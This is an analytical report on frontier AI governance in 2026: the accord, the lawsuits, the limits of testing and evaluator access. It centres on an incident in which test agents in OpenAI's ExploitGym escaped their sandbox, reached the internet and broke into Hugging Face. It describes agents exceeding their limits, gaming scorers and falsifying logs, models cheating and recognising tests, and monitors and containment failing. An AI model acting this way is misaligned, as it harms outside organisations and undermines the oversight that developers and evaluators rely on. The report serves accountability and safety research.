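On 29 September, after a series of incidents in which models had broken into outside systems, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" in the accord's name means artificial intelligence, which Trump had told federal agencies that day to call "super intelligence".

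The text takes up one page, with the signatures on another. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors "the capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team. Staff check that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
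3. An outside auditor or evaluator. Somebody independent of the company assesses whether the controls work.
4. A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

This closely resembles how American public companies oversee their financial reporting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to maintain controls over that reporting and an independent board committee to supervise the outside auditor. Borrowing this model is sensible and addresses the lack of internal audit in many developers' safety frameworks. But Sarbanes-Oxley is a law, under which an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison and auditors of public companies answer to their own regulator.

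The accord has no comparable penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, while Trump called the pledge "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord sets no threshold at which a company must stop, so a developer could build all four layers, learn from its auditor that a model was dangerous and still release it without violating the accord.

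The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the pact only "a start". David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and gave Trump the credit.

In December the companies met Trump's task force on superintelligence, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and added deadlines to their pledge. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. These deadlines make it easier to tell if a company does nothing. But there is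 no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and each company will hire its own auditor.

### The Federal Trade Commission

A company's voluntary promise can become legally enforceable if the company makes it publicly. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the commission has long used it against companies that broke their privacy policies. A developer that advertised its outside audits but ignored their findings might face a similar case.

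The commission is already looking at the industry's safety claims. CBS News reported in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations and sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. These are investigative steps and do not establish that either company broke the law.

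Under the act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The unfairness test, much like the law of recklessness, depends on whether the risk was worth taking. It could apply more easily to a chatbot that harms its users than to an attack on a company that was not a customer.

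If the commission found a violation, it could order a company to change its conduct. It generally cannot fine a company for a first offence under this part of the law, but it could seek fines if the company later broke the order. It has occasionally ordered companies to delete the technology itself. In 2021 it made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

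### California against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the company used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The alleged conduct amounts to recklessness, though Bonta does not have to prove recklessness.

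The complaint's title cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business conduct, and its public nuisance law, which covers conditions that harm a large part of a community, such as a polluted river. The title does not cite SB 53, the state's new frontier AI law.

These older laws give Bonta more power than the new one, SB 53, under which he could seek an injunction only to protect whistleblowers. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in this case he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The Unfair Competition Law also allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and these penalties can add up. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh,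 at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 deceptive communications.

The nuisance claim has some precedent. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling against three companies over lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for home use while knowing it was hazardous. They later settled for $305 million. But courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, partly because it did not want nuisance law to displace the law on defective products.

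OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Being singled out is a fair complaint if Bonta leaves OpenAI's competitors alone, but a poor defence if the whole industry has been careless. The reports and safeguards could matter more, because a judge orders changes mainly to prevent future harm, and OpenAI will presumably argue that its new monitoring already does this. That argument would be easier to believe if outsiders could test the monitoring.

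OpenAI also faces a class action over the same attack under California's computer crime law. According to Duball, the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the company cannot defend itself by saying its agents acted on their own.

### The suit to stop development

Four days before Bonta filed his much narrower case, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups cite past cyberattacks and the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity.

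The nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the complaint calls five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. The nonprofits are asking a judge to accept the critics' whole argument, including its most contested claim, that a developer cannot justify continuing by pointing to its competitors.

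The suit faces other obstacles. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the alleged conduct. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet that test by showing that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the problem. Even then, the nonprofits cannot collect damages or civil penalties. They can win an injunction, but a judge may hesitate to halt a national industry under a general consumer statute, especially while Congress is debating what to do. An order requiring specific safeguards after a specific failure, which is closer to what Bonta wants, would be a much smaller step.

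The suit could affect the companies even if it does not stop them. If a judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents and question executives under oath about risks the companies have so far described in their own words.

### Power without a standard

The June episode contradicts the claim that nobody outside the companies can stop them. Two leading models were off the market within hours of a single letter, without a new statute or a court hearing. Without detailed rules, officials can also react to dangers that legislators did not foresee, which is an advantage when new models arrive every few weeks. A developer that knows it could lose a product overnight also has a reason to be careful before launch.

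But the government's strongest tool was badly matched to the danger, because the letter restricted people by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users that evening, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a British hospital lost access. Everyone lost access only because the company had no quick way to comply more narrowly. The letter also arrived after Anthropic had released Fable widely.

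Export law is weaker still before release. It might keep a developer's foreign employees away from a new model, but it would not stop American staff from running it in a poorly contained test environment. That gap mattered within weeks, when an unreleased OpenAI prototype played the main part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Companies cannot rely on fair treatment either. Anthropic had no published standard to check Fable against before launch, and believed that a rival's model had the same flaw. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who has publicly attacked Anthropic and its executives, is now a vice chair of the task force that sets deadlines under the accord. He may treat every company alike, but outsiders have no rule to judge that by. Officials with this discretion can punish a company they dislike or excuse one they favour, and excusing one would be more dangerous to the public.

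The evidence suggests that the government has power over releases but no dependable system for using it. Amodei's proposed law would partly address this by letting an agency block a release or a training run after testing. To prevent a repeat of what happened in June, the law would also need to require a published standard, written reasons, a deadline for review and a right of appeal. Congress could require all four while keeping the technical details of a jailbreak secret.

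## Whether testing keeps pace with new models

An agency with the power to block a release would need tests to find out which models are dangerous, and so does a company that wants to follow its own safety framework. Some testers say developers give them too little time and access, and newer models are also harder to test.

### What testers do

Testers measure a model's capabilities by giving it tasks that could help someone cause harm. They question it about virology, tell it to break into practice computer systems, or give it a research problem and see how far it gets. Testers learn little about what a model knows when it refuses to answer, so developers sometimes supply a version with weaker safety training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company used such a version to measure how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign.

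Testers also look for jailbreaks that get past the safeguard classifiers. Because Opus 5.5 was so capable at cybersecurity, Anthropic temporarily gave its safeguards a wider margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce the number of harmless requests the classifiers blocked by mistake.

Other tests concern the model's own conduct, such as whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit that puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. The company recently added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to the audit. A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of how a model will do on others. Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far on the audit, but when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers' versions have,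 it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Government institutes in the US and Britain test some models by agreement, and several outside groups specialise in particular areas. METR focuses on how much a model can do on its own, especially in AI research, while Apollo Research looks for deception and other covert misbehaviour, and SecureBio covers biology. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations that METR ran without the developer's involvement, including several of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

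### Why a clean result proves little

A single success shows that a model can do something, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the tester may have phrased the task badly, supplied poor tools or stopped too soon.

Rare behaviour is difficult to rule out even with perfect tests. A model that misbehaves in 0.3 percent of tasks has about a 5 percent chance of completing 1,000 of them without misbehaving (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). If customers then gave it a million similar tasks a day, it would misbehave in about 3,000 of them.

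Testers are also running out of tasks that are hard enough. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the existing trend, partly because of evidence from Anthropic. In biology, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for helping to create new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

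OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a worse problem that month. METR normally sums up a model's ability as a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. But as METR (2026) found, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

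| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, basing this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. That conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than it looks, because METR had to rely on the developer's numbers when its own measurement failed. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

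### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to test its o3 model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts this with the six months OpenAI allowed for GPT-4 in 2023, and quotes a tester who called the change "reckless". Another tester told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a one-week test might have missed them.

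OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Greater efficiency could explain part of the reduction. Testers presumably spent some of GPT-4's six months inventing methods that could be reused on o3. But a newer model can also do more, so testers have more to examine.

Fifteen months later, testers said much the same about the wider industry. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, reports that some had days for testing when they used to have weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. Larger tests also use more computing power, and realistic ones need expensive materials.

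Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test in which models would have to find serious unpublished flaws. Canal said he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 30 of them would therefore cost $1.5 million to $3 million before anyone ran it. One frontier developer told him that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead, which would be cheaper but would mean testing an AI attacker on other people's systems.

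METR gives firmer figures for particular models, but its pre-release work is fairly light. METR (2026) calls its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 preliminary and says it relied largely on information from Anthropic. METR (2026) did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies when it examined Claude Opus 5.5, and METR (2026) examined an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2. The table also includes GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that model's safeguards.

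| Model, 2026 | Testers include | Time for outside testing | Outside access | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** (June) | OpenAI, METR | No duration published | The final model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI added safeguards to match its High ratings in cybersecurity and biology |
| **Claude Mythos 5.1** (September) | Anthropic, METR | 10 business days | The model with visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one staff interview | None known |
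| **Claude Opus 5.5** (September) | Anthropic, Frontier Design, METR | 10 business days for METR | The model, which METR tested on five tasks | Anthropic widened its margin against jailbreaks |
| **Claude Mythos 5.2** (November) | Anthropic, METR | Findings ready 47 days before release | An early snapshot, a questionnaire and a researcher interview | None known |

Tests affected safeguards in two of these cases, but the developers were acting on their own assessments. METR's findings do not appear to have delayed or altered any of the four releases. METR broadly agreed with the developers each time, so this is not in itself a failure, but nobody has yet seen what a developer would do if METR told it that a finished model was too dangerous to release.

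More days of testing would not necessarily have helped. In November, after examining Anthropic's internal data in much more depth, METR reviewed the company's assessment of the models it had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had described METR's lighter tests of Mythos 5 in June as consistent with its own view that automated research was on the expected trend.

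METR's June tests did not measure how fast research was moving inside the company, so METR did not contradict itself. But a system card's statement that outside testing was "consistent" with Anthropic's view could easily have reassured readers too much. To judge whether AI is accelerating a company's research, outsiders need to see inside the company as well as test the model.

### When a model recognises a test

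Volkswagen's diesel cars once passed emissions tests because their software detected the tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Frontier models can do something similar without being programmed to. They may detect signs of a test, such as an invented company name or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave, and behave better than they would in real use.

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against covert action, and the share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But after the training, o3's written reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced the misbehaviour, so the improvement was probably only partly real.

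If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind does not correct the resulting underestimate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises nine tests out of ten. Testers will measure a rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the true figure, and a larger sample would only make them more confident in that result.

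METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. OpenAI had found and reported incidents in which the model cheated or concealed what it had done. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches clumsy misbehaviour would probably catch worse. METR might be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. An ordinary test before release cannot distinguish a model that hides its misbehaviour from one that has really improved. METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell the difference.

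Anthropic's excellent audit scores for Opus 5.5 are open to the same doubt. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, wrote that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on such tests (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Anthropic has added scenarios based on real incidents, which should make the tests harder to recognise, at least until models have learned from those incidents too. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute concluded that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

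### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access that ordinary testers lack. They can watch how a developer trains a model and makes decisions, and they can talk to its staff.

On 18 September, six days after that promise, Anthropic announced Accenture as its first partner. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

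On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes their access to internal tools and systems as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and says the company is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

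The terms for publishing outside reviews have improved. Anthropic could have blocked an outside review of its August risk report entirely, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it neither did so nor removed anything. In June, OpenAI had a similar power over any METR conclusion that depended on confidential information. Under the new arrangement, METR can publish its conclusions about the safety of Anthropic's models without a company veto, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

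Anthropic described its extensive redactions to METR's October assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate purpose, and arguably a safety measure. METR helped readers by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Cotra considers published evidence more valuable than an evaluator's verdict. She argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify cleanly, so evaluators should investigate as scientists do and publish as much as they can. Other developers could then copy what works, and outside scientists could see whether the evaluators had done a good job. Otherwise a company could choose a lenient evaluator without anyone noticing. METR's report on Anthropic is a partial success at best by that standard, though it is far more informative than a few paragraphs in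 a system card.

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors holds as far as access goes. American bank supervisors can examine a bank's records and question its staff throughout the year, without waiting for a launch. But unlike METR, they can do this without the bank's consent, and they can order it to change what it does.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that because of this difference METR is no real check. Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and Gyges thinks METR has too few staff for the job. METR is also socially close to the people it evaluates. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

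Gyges is right about authority. On staffing, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the METR team's work at Anthropic between August and October at about two and a half full-time staff, which is very few for a company of that size. The doubts about independence are also reasonable, but METR's conduct is evidence against the suggestion that it defers to developers. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed a threshold, even though Anthropic had every reason to want its agreement. METR also takes no money from the developers it evaluates.

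Accenture is harder to defend as an independent evaluator, because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, including Claude, and so has some reason not to find Claude unsafe. Auditors had a similar conflict of interest when they sold consulting services to the companies they audited, and Congress restricted the practice in 2002 after Enron collapsed.

Legal power would not solve every problem. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had seen many of the problems but acted too slowly. Bank supervisors also generally keep their findings confidential, whereas METR can publish its own. A stronger arrangement would combine METR's right to publish with a regulator's right of entry and power to act. The law that Amodei proposed in November would partly do this.

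### Testing after release, and by machine

Developers respond to complaints about short deadlines by saying that testing continues after release. In August, for example, OpenAI repeated its assessments of dangerous capabilities and safeguards for updated versions of GPT-5.6. Millions of customers will also try things that no tester thought of, and the company can change its classifiers overnight when it learns of a problem. Finding and fixing problems after release, like iterative deployment in general, helps with faults that do limited harm but not with irreversible harm.

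Automation helps more with some parts of testing than with others. Automated tests can put each new model through thousands of simulated scenarios in a few days, which no human team could do, and they make it easy to compare one model with the next. But running the same tests faster would not have solved the problems METR had with two models. It could not find the limits of Mythos 5 because it lacked hard enough tasks, and it could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because people had to decide what counted as cheating.

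Skilled people with time and access still find weaknesses that companies have missed. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In the autumn, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. Each lasted longer than the ten business days METR had for either Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5, and they tested the safeguards developers rely on before a model has any customers.

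Several evaluators now think the main test should happen before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told his followers after the Hugging Face attack that a clever misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". Testing earlier is also dangerous, because the attack began during a test and a test environment has to contain a model whose abilities nobody has yet measured.

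METR has already run an assessment that was not tied to model launches. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, so that it could assess the risk from agents working inside the companies. METR looked at what each company was using during a chosen four-week window, whether or not a release was near. If developers agreed to repeat the exercise every few months, hurried launches would no longer cut the testing short, and it would also cover models that were never released.

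## What the incidents of 2026 show

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is one of the best-documented failures of control in the industry. OpenAI published a detailed technical report and let outside researchers read what the agents had written to themselves and to each other. Critics and defenders of the industry therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about how to interpret them.

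### How agents in a test attacked a real company

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each one, a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve some hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from the internet. It also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. OpenAI gives this sequence:

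- 12 May: An agent that needs a missing file leaves a note for other agents on an internal server that supplies them with software. Others find the note and start leaving their own.
- 26 May: Agents use the same server to reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices both the message board and the forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: A security tool raises an alarm. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using the message board, but the on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the run.
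- 4–7 July: Heavy traffic from the agents knocks out the server. Responders discover that agents have gained administrator control of it, so they take it offline and rebuild it with known weaknesses closed. Cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July.
- 8 July: Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board.
- 10–13 July: Agents find working login details for Hugging Face accounts on the internet and use them to get into the company's systems.
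- 16 July: Hugging Face publicly reports a break-in. OpenAI does not yet know that its own agents were responsible.
- 19–21 July: An alarm about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. The two companies compare notes on 20 July, and OpenAI discloses its part the next day.

OpenAI's first public account made the discovery sound like a joint success. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, the company said its security team had discovered the strange activity, Hugging Face had detected and stopped it on its own systems, and the two teams had then connected. The dates reflect less well on OpenAI. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask if the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and it was about the takeover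 of one of OpenAI's research clusters, not the break-in at Hugging Face.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's dataset service and gained administrator access to at least one cluster of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories, copied some private data, and collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that the attack involved roughly 17,600 separate actions and that the agents also got into four accounts on four other services. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never went into use.

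### What the agents were after

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so no more than about 6 percent used the board.

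Most of those that did had an impossible task. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for records showing how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

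Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but most joined in anyway. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused, and others took risks that could ruin their own tasks to gather information for the group, the behaviour that alarmed Amodei.

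The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found at least one faked entry in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. These entries were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. That is only partly reassuring, because human investigators rely on the same records.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training or how OpenAI handled the warnings. The investigators could not run the unreleased prototype that was mainly responsible, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, though the investigators say it withheld nothing important beyond what they noted. They also disclose that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting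 in outsiders affected some of their judgement calls in drafting.

METR thinks a full investigation should also trace misbehaviour to its origins in training and check that the planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The public has only OpenAI's word on this point. OpenAI says that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of conduct, as when an agent broke into the place where a reference answer was stored, copied it and earned a high score. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American air crash, by law if necessary. The comparison is a good one because crash investigators can ask why people ignored a warning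 as well as what the machine did.

### Similar failures elsewhere

Anthropic's agents also got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls this an escape, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the models did not technically escape their sandbox, because Anthropic had accidentally given them internet access. This makes the incidents less alarming as evidence that models can break containment, but it reflects worse on the company, since a simple staff mistake was enough to expose three organisations to a model under test.

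Meta has disclosed a similar problem, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Because three large developers are affected, the failures are hard to blame on one careless team. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* draws a similar conclusion and asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

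OpenAI has had other incidents. In June, one of its agents got around restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. The authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. TechSpot also describes agents that used other people's keys to get data from the US Census Bureau, and a model that published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. The research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. None of these incidents is known to have done much harm, but they make it harder to treat the July attack as a freak event, because agents were taking similar shortcuts in unrelated work.

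### What OpenAI stopped, and what let it resume

OpenAI halted work three times between July and October 2026, for different reasons and on different terms.

| | Trigger | What OpenAI stopped | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From 20 July** | Discovery of its part in the break-in | ExploitGym; frontier models in research that could run code or use tools with internet access; from 25 July, all use of the main model responsible | Approval of each kind of work separately, under tighter isolation; the main model went into restricted storage |
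| **Two weeks, announced 18 August** | The break-in, and early evidence that Astra had "Critical" cyber abilities | Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring; its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones tested the safeguards |
| **20 September to 1 October** | An agent in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Proof that it had closed the gap, and further attacks on the system by its own testers |

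Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had halted part of its development over safety, and that the company's safety framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. If so, this is one of the few known cases in which a company paused development when its framework required it to. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Yet OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names the break-in as one of two developments behind the slowdown, and OpenAI's August account of the break-in lists the delay to its training runs among the company's responses.

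The August pause also covered only one training method on one group of models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. Less than a month later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

The September pause was slightly shorter but much broader. The agent that contacted an outside chatbot was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it had found a gap in the network controls. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the two assumptions behind OpenAI's safety case for that training run, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but the run continued for hours because the automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI abandoned that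 model and planned to train a new one with better alignment.

The rules that followed deal with both faults. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now keeps frontier training offline and requires a job to stop automatically if monitoring detects that its model has got online anyway. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new environment, they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI deserves credit for looking for these flaws and publishing them. The flaws also show how difficult containment is, because three months of urgent work had still left weaknesses of the kinds that agents had exploited in July.

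### Two readings of the same facts

Critics say the controls failed in ways the companies had warned about. Researchers have known for at least a decade that AI systems cheat to earn rewards, and OpenAI had published work on the subject. In early July, OpenAI closed the weaknesses it knew of, but its agents were back on the internet within two days. It tightened its controls again in August, but another agent got out in September. The victim of the July attack noticed it before the company responsible did.

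Defenders say OpenAI found its problems, admitted them and fixed them before anyone suffered serious damage. It disclosed its role one day after discovering it, gave outsiders more than a thousand transcripts, and delayed valuable research. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. Its detection also improved. In July, the alarm at OpenAI came eight days after the first theft of Hugging Face's secrets. In September, it took 15 minutes, and the most serious thing the agent had done was consult a chatbot.

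The defenders' account fits what happened after 20 July much better than what happened before. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, ended the attack. By then, many of the agents' runs had already finished early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The damage stayed limited partly because the agents were only trying to get a better test score. Nobody asked the investigators to find out whether the same agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so the limited damage is weak evidence that damage from the next failure would be limited too.

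In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That may be too pessimistic, since a smaller warning came only a few weeks later. But a later model may not write down its plans as plainly as the agents did in July.

### Was OpenAI reckless?

The risk in July was clearly substantial by the standard of the *Model Penal Code*. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computers, and agents had been getting onto the internet without permission since May.

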